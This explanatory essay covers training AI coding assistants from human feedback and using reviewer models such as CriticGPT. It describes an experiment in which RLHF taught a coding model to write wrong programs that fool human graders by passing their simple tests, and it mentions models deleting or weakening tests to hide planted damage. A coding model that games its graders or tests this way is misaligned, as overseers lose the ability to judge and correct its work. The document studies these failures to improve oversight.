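# Training AI coding assistants from human feedback on large software projects, and the use of reviewer models

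## Why a person cannot grade a whole application, and what a reviewer model is for

An AI coding assistant is a language model that writes and changes software at a person's request. Early assistants finished a line or wrote a single function. Current ones work through a whole project, reading files, running commands and editing code in many places before they return a result. Developers want these assistants to write software that people would judge to be good, and one way to train them to do so is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pieces of a model's work, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce work that the second model scores highly.

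Training from human feedback depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. They mostly can for a twenty-line function, but they need help with a 30,000-line application, and AI researchers have proposed having another model read the code first. The *coding model* is the model being trained, and it writes the code. A *reviewer model* examines code, either to inform a person's judgment or to supply a training signal itself. A *grader* is a person whose judgments of code are used in training.

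A software project is stored in a repository, which contains all its files and their history. To change the project, a developer prepares a diff, a list of the lines to add and remove, and submits it as a pull request for colleagues to review before anyone merges it. Many projects also have a test suite, a set of programs that run the code and check whether it behaves as expected. A coding model receives a request, edits the repository and returns a diff, or returns a new repository if it starts from nothing.

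### How judgments become a training signal

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores any output. Finally, the reward model scores the language model's outputs, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

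The link between a person's choice and a score is a formula that statisticians have used since the 1950s:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the score of version A, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% probability that A is chosen. A lead of 1 point for A gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score has no meaning by itself, as with a chess rating. The formula has no term for whether A is in fact better, so the reward model learns what people choose, even when they choose badly.

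Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought this formula to modern reinforcement learning, in a setting where judging was easy. Contractors watched two video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. They took three to five seconds on average to answer, and between half an hour and five hours of human time was enough for a task. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, which accounts for accidental mistakes but not for a person who errs in the same direction every time.

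RLHF is no longer the only method used at this stage of training. Lambert discusses it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. For code, the obvious checker is a test suite. Human feedback is still needed, partly because a test suite covers only what somebody thought to test, and a new application has no test suite until somebody writes one. Running unfamiliar code can also take a lot of work. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists incomplete programs and the need for special hardware or exact software versions among the obstacles.

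Another reason is that people care about more than how code behaves. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 73 experts a total of 2,944 pairs of short Python programs. Both programs in a pair were meant to work, but they differed in how heavily they were commented, how far they were split into functions, how readable they were or how efficient their algorithms were. The experts rated their preference on a six-point scale with no neutral middle. No test suite could supply such ratings. But the ratings also show that a preference label combines several judgements, so a label favouring version A does not record whether A had fewer bugs or just more agreeable comments.

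### What makes many files hard to judge

The obvious difficulty is the amount of code, which causes many of the other difficulties. A person can hold a single function in mind but not 300 files, so they have to decide what to skip.

Other faults arise from how files interact. For example, if one file records a session's length in seconds and another reads the number as milliseconds, each file looks correct on its own, but the application logs users out almost immediately. A diff can make these faults harder to see because it lists only the lines that changed. If a coding model changes what a function returns, the line that now fails may be in an old file that calls the function and doesn't appear in the diff. An application with 300 files has 44,850 pairs of files. Only a small share of those pairs interact, but the grader has to work out which.

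Some requirements appear nowhere in the code or the request. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a set of small functions, each with one planted bug that violates only the conventions of a particular trade. One function divides an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days where the convention calls for the actual number of days. Another schedules aircraft maintenance only when both the flight hours and the number of cycles pass their limits, though either should be enough. A grader who doesn't know insurance or aviation would find nothing wrong with either function. A reviewer model can also miss such bugs. In these experiments, AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was and which family of models did the reviewing.

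Other defects don't show when a person grades the application because they haven't caused problems yet. A database query that is quick with a hundred customers may stall with a million. A tangled design works until someone has to add a feature. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, lists delayed effects, highly technical material and complexity among the reasons why people can't judge some outcomes directly.

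These difficulties are of two kinds. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) distinguishes work that is too difficult for any human to supervise from work that people could judge but that models produce too quickly and in too great a quantity. Most of an ordinary business application is of the second kind, because a competent developer could assess any one page of it, given time. But a grader without the relevant background could not judge the insurance formula even with more time. A tool that points to the right page may be all the grader needs when there is too much material, but when the material is beyond the grader's knowledge, the grader has to either trust the tool or get evidence from it that they can follow.

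### How many hours a judgment would take

Studies of human code review give a rough idea of how long reviewing code takes. The best-known figures come from Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product for ten months, completing 2,500 reviews that covered 3.2 million lines. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an account of the study by the firm that made the reviewing tool, recommends going no faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a review exceeded 200 lines, and the article puts the limit of useful concentration at 60 to 90 minutes.

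At the vendor's rate of 400 lines an hour, reading 30,000 lines takes 75 hours. In RLHF the grader compares two versions, so one label takes 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. That rate may well be too high. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. It found that a rate of 200 lines an hour or less was effective, meaning that the review caught more than half of the defects. At 200 lines an hour the comparison takes 300 hours, and the grader may still miss a good part of the bugs.

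One label is of little use, however. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT, took about 50,000 comparisons, according to *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay by Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI on making AI systems act as people intend. At 150 hours each, 50,000 comparisons would take 7.5 million hours, or 3,750 people working for a year. Methods that need fewer labels help. Ye and Benton trained a model to write research plans and matched the result of full expert supervision with a tenth of the expert judgments (the "expert" was itself a stronger model). But a tenth of the comparisons would still take 750,000 hours, because each one would still take 150.

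A fair objection to this arithmetic is that nobody would grade that way. A grader would start both applications, click through them and look at a few files. If both versions began from the same repository, the grader would read only the two diffs, of perhaps a few hundred lines. The objection holds for changes to existing projects, which take something like an hour to grade. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for coding models, three full-time professionals checked an automated judge's verdicts on 946 attempts at repository tasks and averaged one an hour. They had the problem description, a reference solution and logs from running the code, which people who grade for model training often lack.

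So a person with good materials can carefully judge one change in an hour. For a new application, the shortcut is to judge what shows on the screen. This is a reasonable way to check whether a button works, but it reveals little about whether passwords are stored safely. Labels given this way are incomplete, and they have other problems too.

### What a wrong label does

Suppose that version A of an application is sound and version B has a serious bug. The grader notices the bug 20% of the time and then correctly prefers A. The other 80% of the time the grader sees two working applications and guesses, so half of those labels are right as well:

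0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60

Sixty per cent of labels are correct. That is poor, but the errors are random, so more labels can make up for them. If 101 graders labelled such a pair independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. A reward model gets a similar benefit from pooling many pairs with the same kind of flaw. In the preference formula, 60% corresponds to a lead of about 0.4 points for the sound version, so training still pushes weakly in the right direction.

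Now change one assumption. When the grader misses the bug, B looks more finished. Perhaps the model spent its effort on the layout and wrote confident comments, and the grader prefers B 70% of the time:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

Because only 44% of the labels are right, the reward model that fits them best scores the buggy version about 0.24 points higher, and training then makes such versions more common. More data makes this worse, since the majority of 101 graders would be right about 11% of the time, and the majority of a thousand almost never.

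| Bugs the grader notices | Right labels if the grader otherwise guesses | Right labels if the grader otherwise prefers the buggy version 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 44% |
| 50% | 75% | 65% |
| 80% | 90% | 86% |

With the 70% tilt, labels are correct more than half the time once the grader notices about 29% of the bugs, so a reviewer model has a fairly modest target. If it raised the share of bugs the grader notices from 20% to 50%, the training signal would penalise bugs instead of rewarding them.

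The 20% and the 70% are invented, and people do considerably better on short programs. Liu and colleagues had three developers judge each pair of solutions to small programming problems. When one solution was correct and the other failed its tests, the majority vote picked the correct one in 84.9% of cases. But the judging was slow. Across all the kinds of pairs in the study, a pair took the three developers a combined 23.4 minutes, at an estimated cost of $6.10.

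On security the score fell to 59.7%, although no developer had reported low confidence. The developers marked 73.9% of the security pairs as equally safe, and the scoring gave half a point for a tie. They picked a safer option in about 26 of every 100 pairs, and were right in about 23 of those. Mostly, they did not see the flaw, an error that falls in the harmless row of the first calculation. But they were allowed to declare a tie. A grader who must choose will break the tie on some other ground, and whether the error is still harmless depends on what that ground is.

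Some evidence suggests that graders can judge code by its appearance. Liu and colleagues removed comments from part of the data they used to train reviewer models, because comments written by a language model may let faulty code "sound right". When they showed commented code to two of the trained models, accuracy in picking the correct program fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the other. These graders were models, so the result is only suggestive for people. But training steadily pushes a coding model toward whatever graders respond to, and in one experiment it taught a model to fool its graders. The tilt in the second calculation is therefore better treated as something that can grow during training than as a fixed trait of the grader.

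### A second model to point at the bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to list bugs in ChatGPT's code. The paper calls RLHF "fundamentally limited by the capacity of humans to correctly evaluate model output". Leike, a co-author, had made the same case in a 2023 podcast interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He said that RLHF will not scale, because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing. He used the term *scalable oversight* for techniques in which AI helps people evaluate difficult work.

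Leike (2023), in a February talk titled *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, imagines a language model that writes an entire codebase. People will not judge the code reliably, because human reviewers routinely miss bugs, which in Leike's view is why so much faulty software is in use. A second language model can help by pointing out possible bugs, such as a line that does the wrong thing on a particular input. Instead of searching 30,000 lines, the person can go to that line, try the input and see whether the claim holds.

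This rests on a principle that Leike states as "evaluation is easier than generation". A related formal idea in computer science is that finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take an enormous amount of computing, while checking a proposed trip is quick. Leike's essay also gives the examples of spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers who compare phones they could not build. Another example is academic reviewing. A paper might take over a thousand hours to write and four reviewers perhaps twelve hours to assess, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time.

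Leike grants exceptions to the rule that judging work is easier than producing it. It is harder to tell whether a signature is genuine than to sign your own name, and harder to recognise an encrypted file as a picture of a dog than to encrypt the picture. For code, he leaves open whether judging a program is still easier than writing it if the judge may not run it. This matters because someone who fears that the code contains a deliberate trap can't simply run it to see what happens. Leike concedes that rewriting the program from scratch could then be less work than finding the hidden flaw.

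The principle also covers less than it may seem to. Confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is usually easy, but a list of bugs does not make it easy to confirm that no others remain. Leike notes that in the codebase example, the grader can verify each bug the assistant reports, but the assistant may not report them all. Even a single report can be hard to check if the only proof of the bug is a long and complicated test. The grader may then need another assistant to look for mistakes in the test.

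In 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed training a series of models, each of which helps people judge the work of the next, more capable one. They called this recursive reward modelling. Developers train the first model on tasks that people can judge unaided. In software, that model might learn to find faults in single functions, where graders can check its answers, and then help them grade a model that builds applications. The 2018 paper's example is a model that writes a fantasy novel. Reading the whole book for every judgment would take too long, so assistant models summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel.

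Leike and colleagues acknowledged two weak points. First, the assistants must together cover every aspect of the work. If none of them examines some aspect, training may push it in any direction. This could happen to an application's security if the person grading it had help with its features and layout but not its security. Second, they did not know whether errors accumulate, so that small mistakes by the assistant become larger ones in the model it helps to train. They hoped the process could be made to correct itself, but left this as an open question.

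In the 2023 talk, Leike also proposed a way to test whether such assistance works. Researchers would plant a flaw in a piece of work, show people either the original or the flawed version, with or without the assistant, and count how often they find the flaw. He did not yet have results for code, but model-written criticism had helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries of texts.

Researchers have since given reviewer models three jobs, which differ in how much they leave for the grader to check. A reviewer model can summarise what the code does, so that the grader reads two pages instead of 30,000 lines, but a grader who reads only the summary can't tell what it omits. It can list bugs, as in Leike's example, and the grader can then test each one. Or it can compare two versions and say which is better, which comes closest to replacing the grader.

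The savings are largest for that last job. In Liu and colleagues' study, the model that judged correctness best, Llama 3.1 405B, cost about a hundredth as much per pair as the three developers. It picked the correct program in 68.9% of cases, compared with 84.9% for the developers, and the more secure program in 99.0%, compared with 59.7%. The study used models from 2024, and the correctness figure in particular is out of date. A verdict without reasons is also the hardest output for a person to check, and it can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the code. When Mokhova and colleagues swapped the order of the two programs in each pair, one small model, Qwen3-8B, still chose the same position every time.

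## An experiment in which training taught a model to fool its graders

The label calculation used invented numbers and held the grader's weaknesses fixed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens to those weaknesses when a model trains against them. People judged programs that a coding model wrote before and after training. They approved more of the programs written after training, although hardly any more of those programs worked.

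### The puzzles, the graders and the reward

The coding model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model that Wen and colleagues first trained to imitate correct solutions. Its tasks came from APPS, a collection of difficult programming puzzles. Each puzzle has a written description and an average of 34 tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its puzzle's tests, so Wen and colleagues could check correctness without relying on the graders, which developers of real applications usually cannot do.

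The graders were ten university students who knew Python well, most of them studying computer science or electronic engineering. Wen and colleagues had hired 20, given each ten practice programs, and dropped those who were careless or who cheated, for instance by submitting answers that looked like ChatGPT's. The graders had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and did not know whether the program came from before or after training. They then rated their confidence that the program was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. A right verdict given with full confidence paid $9, and a wrong one paid $1.

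Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of code to train a reward model, so they watched how students judged it in a pilot study. The students mostly wrote short tests with simple inputs, an average of 2.4 per program. The researchers designed the reward to imitate this, so a program scored 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its puzzle and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were those that most of the model's early attempts had passed.

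The reward imitated a student's judgment fairly well. Its correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59 (1 would be perfect agreement), close to the 0.63 correlation between one student and another. The full set of tests matched the students less well, at 0.49. No student took part in the training, so the experiment simulates RLHF for code and uses real people only to measure the result.

### More approval, little more correctness

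Wen and colleagues used 250 puzzles to compare the model's answers before and after training. The students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share of correct answers barely increased. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The most telling result comes from puzzles that the model got wrong both before and after training. Students approved 29.6% of the earlier wrong programs and 47.9% of the later ones. A change in difficulty can't explain the rise, because the puzzles are the same. The students didn't put less effort into checking the later programs either. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

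Nine of the ten students made more mistakes on the later programs. With so few graders, the increase is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), so its direction is more reliable than its exact size. Still, the share of wrong programs that graders held back fell by 18 percentage points, and in the label calculation a drop that large could decide whether training penalised or rewarded bugs.

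### How the errors became harder to see

Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. The remaining errors were in cases the students did not think to try.

The programs also became harder to read. Programmers usually divide code into small named functions, each with one job. The trained model wrote fewer of these and more tangled loops and conditions. Students who could not follow the logic relied on their tests, which the programs passed. The trained model also made fewer of the familiar mistakes that students often looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

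In one example, the earlier program passed 58.1% of the puzzle's full set of tests, and the later one passed only 32.6%. The earlier program had a clear structure, and the student saw from reading it that it had left out a condition. The later program was too convoluted to check by reading, so the student wrote three tests and accepted the program when it passed them all.

### Why this needs no intent to deceive

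Nothing in the training rewarded the model for confusing anyone. The algorithm sampled programs from the model, ran two easy tests on each, and made the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. A program that passed both tests but failed on every large or unusual input scored 1, the same as a correct program, so fixing those failures would not have raised its score.

Suppose 20% of a model's programs are correct, 30% are wrong but pass the easy tests, and 50% fail even those, so the average reward is 0.5. Training then moves 30 percentage points from the last group to the middle one. The average reward rises to 0.8, while correctness stays at 20%. The share of wrong programs that pass the easy tests doubles, from 37.5% to 75%. A grader who relies on easy tests will now approve twice as many wrong programs, though the model has learned nothing about graders. This invented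 example suggests that part of the effect is almost mechanical, because training removed the errors that were easy to catch and left the others.

A control run supports this account. Wen and colleagues trained another copy of the model with a reward for passing all the tests. This time correctness improved, and the share of wrong programs that students approved rose much less. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from the gap between the reward and real correctness, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

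Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model from this experiment. This may be because there was no hidden plan to detect, or because the detector doesn't transfer well between models.

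### A challenge to the experiment

*Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025), by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, disputes that this was a normal training set-up. They mainly criticise the other half of the original paper, in which a model answered questions about long stories. They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that, in roughly 87% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model received none of the story. When they supplied full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They tested only one of the original paper's two question-answering set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

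Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, but they found related problems in its code. About a third of the puzzle descriptions exceeded the length limit and lost their endings. The model's answers were limited to 384 tokens (word fragments), or a few dozen lines, which may have pushed it towards dense code. This is another possible explanation for the loss of readability, but it accounts less well for the lack of progress on correctness, because the control run did make progress, presumably under the same limits. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

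In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, Wen and colleagues said that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that they had used flawed rewards deliberately because real supervision is flawed too. Neither side disputes that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They disagree about how strongly that incentive would show in a well-built training run, which can't be determined from the programming figures.

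Other features of the experiment also limit what it implies for large projects. The model is small and dates from early 2024, and a better one would solve more of these puzzles, leaving fewer wrong programs for graders to miss. The students judged single programs as right or wrong, whereas RLHF graders usually compare two versions. A reward model trained on thousands of careful judgments should also be harder to satisfy than two easy tests.

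The ten-minute limit still gave the students more time per line than anyone grading a 30,000-line application will have. For a few dozen lines, it allowed a pace close to or slower than the 200 lines an hour at which Kemerer and Paulk found reviews effective. The students could also run every program immediately, and no program had other files to break. If anything, a grader of a whole application depends more on shortcuts than the students did.

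### The shortcuts developers take

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding models that plan and carry out changes by themselves. Most were experienced, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

They did much of their supervision before the model wrote any code, by limiting what it could touch, agreeing on a plan with it and breaking large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched it work. Most of what they described was review after the fact, which they found hard because they had not written the code and so did not know it well. Each time they asked for a correction, they also felt they had to review everything again, since the model might have changed something elsewhere.

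The developers coped by taking shortcuts. Some checked the model's plan and assumed the code followed it. Some skimmed the changed files or the model's summary of them. When the work involved an unfamiliar library or programming language, they tended to trust the model, and one gained confidence when two models gave similar answers. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that, with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code.

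Wen and colleagues built that last habit into their reward and showed what can happen when a model trains against it. The interviews suggest that professionals with no ten-minute limit rely on it too, though not all of them did so all the time. One developer, who worked on a larger system, told the interviewers, "I read every single line." Others were strict with established products and relaxed about prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on what people told them and did not count the bugs that got through. The developers also mostly gave their models small tasks, so the study covers the easier cases.

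### What comment counts can show

Records of code review cover far more people, though in much less detail. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests. They counted the comments that human reviewers attached to particular lines, per thousand lines changed.

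By June 2026 this rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Repositories that were active throughout show a similar fall, so the arrival of new projects does not explain it. The share of pull requests that received any human review changed much less. It stayed near 80% where Bodkin and colleagues detected no AI use, and was typically about 8 points lower where they did. That gap disappears when the repositories are weighted differently.

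The number of comments per thousand lines can fall because reviewers comment less or because pull requests get longer. Bodkin and colleagues' published monthly totals can be used to separate these causes. The last column and the line counts below come from dividing those totals. They exclude accounts that submit very large numbers of pull requests.

| Merged pull requests with human review | Lines changed per pull request | Comments per 1,000 lines | Comments per pull request |
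|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | 366 | 3.96 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no AI use detected | 603 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, AI use detected | 772 | 1.44 | 1.11 |

Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each pull request. Comments fell even further relative to the amount of code, mostly because the changes got longer. Their length rose by 65% in one group and more than doubled in the other. The near-identical figures in the last column also make it hard to blame AI-written code alone, although the group with no detected AI use surely contains some, since many tools leave no trace.

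A comment is evidence that somebody looked at a line, but the lack of one is ambiguous. The reviewer may have skimmed the code, or read it closely and found nothing wrong. An automated reviewer may have raised the point first, or the discussion may have happened in a chat. The line counts also include generated files that nobody would normally read. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat a falling comment rate as a reason to look more closely at a team's work, and they do not set a level below which review has failed.

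*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) removes some of this uncertainty by following the same 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into line comments fell by 22%. The typical pull request did not get longer, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell. The paper attributes these trends to reviewers becoming used to approving, though they may also have learned, correctly, which changes they could trust.

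Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code (cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 2026). The reviewers may have been more careful with AI-generated code, or it may have had more problems to fix. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues found that most AI-generated pull requests in their dataset received no review, and that AI systems did most of the reviewing on the rest. Some of the human activity consisted of instructions to a coding model, so a count of human comments may include messages that don't assess the code.

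These studies of working developers had no answer key, so they could not measure how many bugs the reviewers missed. Wen and colleagues could count the missed bugs because they had an answer key. Their result matters for testing any tool meant to help graders, because a reviewer model that finds ordinary bugs may still miss those that remain after a coding model has been trained to win human approval. They note that most research on assistance for graders had not tested it on misleading errors of this kind.

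## CriticGPT, a model trained to list bugs in ChatGPT's code

In June 2024 OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a programming question together with ChatGPT's answer and lists the bugs it finds. CriticGPT read only a few dozen lines at a time, and by late 2026 it has been superseded by tools such as Codex code review and SWE-Review, which search and run the whole repository. But McAleese and colleagues described its training in detail, including an experiment where it didn't help and the one test they lacked the resources to run.

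### A first test on summaries

CriticGPT's predecessor, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), found flaws in summaries of short stories, Wikipedia articles and news. Contractors summarised one aspect of a text, such as its setting, and critiqued other summaries. OpenAI then trained the model to imitate the critiques. One critique in the data was that a summary describing a medieval kingdom should have mentioned that the kingdom is in a video game.

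In the main experiment, contractors listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the model, any of which they could adopt with a click. Those with help listed about 50% more flaws. Adopting a critique takes less effort than checking it, so some of the extra flaws might have been spurious. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked some writers to hide a flaw in their summaries and record what it was. Contractors found the hidden flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers judged nearly the same share of critiques valid in both groups, 73% without help and 71% with it.

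Seeing critiques also lowered contractors' ratings of summaries written by the model, from an average of 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. RLHF trains models on ratings and choices, so this drop is arguably more relevant than the longer lists of flaws. Saunders and colleagues named training on judgments made with the help of critiques as a next step, but did not try it.

The task was easy. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called the result surprisingly strong for such a task. He wondered whether the contractors weren't very careful, or whether even a weak model is good at noticing stray flaws.

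However, the model was better at telling that a summary was flawed than at naming the flaw, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. This matters for code because a grader can check a stated bug but can do little with a general warning that the code is wrong.

### Planting a bug and ranking the critiques

McAleese and colleagues used real requests from ChatGPT's training data, keeping those where at least half of the answer was Python code. CriticGPT quotes parts of the code and comments on each. One request was for a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's answer checked whether the file's full path started with the characters "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that line and commented that a folder with a similar name would defeat the check. A grader can confirm this with one test, using a file in /safedir-old, which would pass the check.

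To create training data, a contractor first edited one of ChatGPT's answers so that it contained a subtle bug. In the paper's example, a function should return n separate empty lists. The first line below is the correct version, and the second is the contractor's replacement:

```
[ [] for _ in range(n) ]
[ [] ] * n
```

If n is 3, the results of both lines print as three empty lists. But the second line creates a single list and refers to it three times, so adding an item to one adds it to all three. Anyone who tests the function by looking at what it returns will see nothing wrong.

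The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also ran an existing reviewer model on the altered code, and were asked to insert bugs that the model missed in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this requirement strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. They replaced the reviewer model twice during the project, so many of the bugs were tested against an early version of CriticGPT.

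Next, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed anything severe and whether it described a problem that didn't exist, and also gave it an overall score. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used it to train CriticGPT, as in ordinary RLHF but with critiques in place of answers.

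McAleese and colleagues say the large majority of their training data is code with planted bugs, but their token counts suggest a more even mix of about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones. Either way, contractors could produce a data set this small in a few months.

### Why planted bugs made better training data

Having contractors rank critiques of ordinary answers, with no planted bugs, would have been simpler but less reliable, because a contractor who ranks critiques of unfamiliar code has much the same problem as a grader. If both critiques miss a bug, the contractor will probably miss it too. If one makes an obscure claim about a library, the contractor may be unable to check it and may just choose the better-written critique. Many ordinary answers also contain no serious bug, so there is little to learn from them.

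When a bug has been planted in the code, the contractor already knows what is wrong and only has to check whether the critique mentions it. Contractors agreed with one another much more on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better overall when they had a description of a known bug.

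McAleese and colleagues also trained reviewer models on unaltered code alone. These did much worse, both on planted bugs and on bugs that ChatGPT had produced. GPT-4 judged this comparison, so the evidence is weaker than for the main results. The researchers suspect that lower agreement between contractors led to a worse reward model. This fits the label calculation, in which a reward model can learn less from each label as the labels get closer to random.

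A drawback of using bugs planted by contractors is that they differ from a language model's own mistakes. The planted bugs were more severe than ChatGPT's own and harder to spot. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT tended to leave out kinds of error that contractors had rarely planted. McAleese and colleagues suggested training a model to plant bugs that look more like the coding model's own.

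Later projects have taken up the idea in different ways. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a model that learns from real bug fixes to turn the corrected file back into the faulty one. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and Lee (2025) had coding models add features to existing projects and collected the bugs the models accidentally introduced. A bug-fixing model trained on 1,200 of these bugs did 2% better than one trained on 3,000 bugs from other collections. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), researchers instruct a model to remove code from several files and then delete or weaken tests that would reveal the damage. These bugs are also meant for training a model that fixes code. More realistic bugs would probably help train a reviewer model too, but these experiments did not test that.

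### Searching for a longer critique

Reinforcement learning led CriticGPT to raise fewer points than ChatGPT did when reviewing the same code. A larger share of those points were correct, but CriticGPT could miss bugs that ChatGPT reported, so its precision rose and its recall fell. McAleese and colleagues countered the drop in recall with a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which needs no further training.

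The procedure starts by inserting the mark that opens a quotation, so the model has to quote some part of the code and comment on it. The model does this four times, and the reward model picks the two best results. Each of these then gets another opening mark and four new continuations. After four rounds there are 28 critiques of different lengths (4 from the first round and 8 from each of the other three). The procedure returns the one with the highest value of

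rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights

Here rm_score is the reward model's score, num_highlights is the number of quoted passages, and LENGTH_MODIFIER is a number that the researchers set. As an invented example, suppose that one critique has two highlights and a reward model score of 1.5, and another has five highlights and a score of 0.9. With a modifier of 0.1, the first critique scores higher overall, 1.7 to 1.4, but with a modifier of 0.3 the second does, 2.4 to 2.1. The standard version of CriticGPT used a setting that produced four highlights on average.

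Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more trivial complaints and invented problems. The modifier lets researchers adjust this tradeoff, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting is best for RLHF. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of training labels at each setting, which was too expensive.

The earlier label calculation gives a rough idea of what is at stake. With a grader who leans towards the buggy version, correct labels rose from 44% to 65% when the share of bugs noticed rose from 20% to 50%. Suppose that a reviewer model brings about this improvement, but that in some fraction h of pairs, one of its invented bugs persuades the grader to reject the sound version. The share of correct labels becomes

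(1 − h) × 0.65

It falls below 50% when h exceeds 23%, and below the unassisted 44% when h exceeds 32%. On these assumptions, a reviewer model can raise quite a few false alarms and still improve the labels. The effect on the labels depends on how many false alarms the grader believes, and so on how easy they are to check.

### Against paid reviewers

The people in the comparison came from the pool of contractors who trained ChatGPT, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took about 50 minutes per critique. The answers in the training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens, or a few dozen lines, so the contractors worked far more slowly than the 200 lines an hour at which Kemerer and Paulk found reviews effective.

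The contractors still caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT, and other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the difference to a combination of three causes, in order of importance: people wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked knowledge (for instance of a particular Python library), and some of the bugs were hard to spot. They add that some people could surely outperform the models. The contractors represent the workforce that trained ChatGPT, which is the relevant comparison for RLHF, but they are not the best reviewers available.

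CriticGPT was trained on planted bugs, so naturally occurring bugs are a fairer test. On these, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to an unassisted person's in 62.8% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. An even match would give 50%, so the advantage is clear but moderate.

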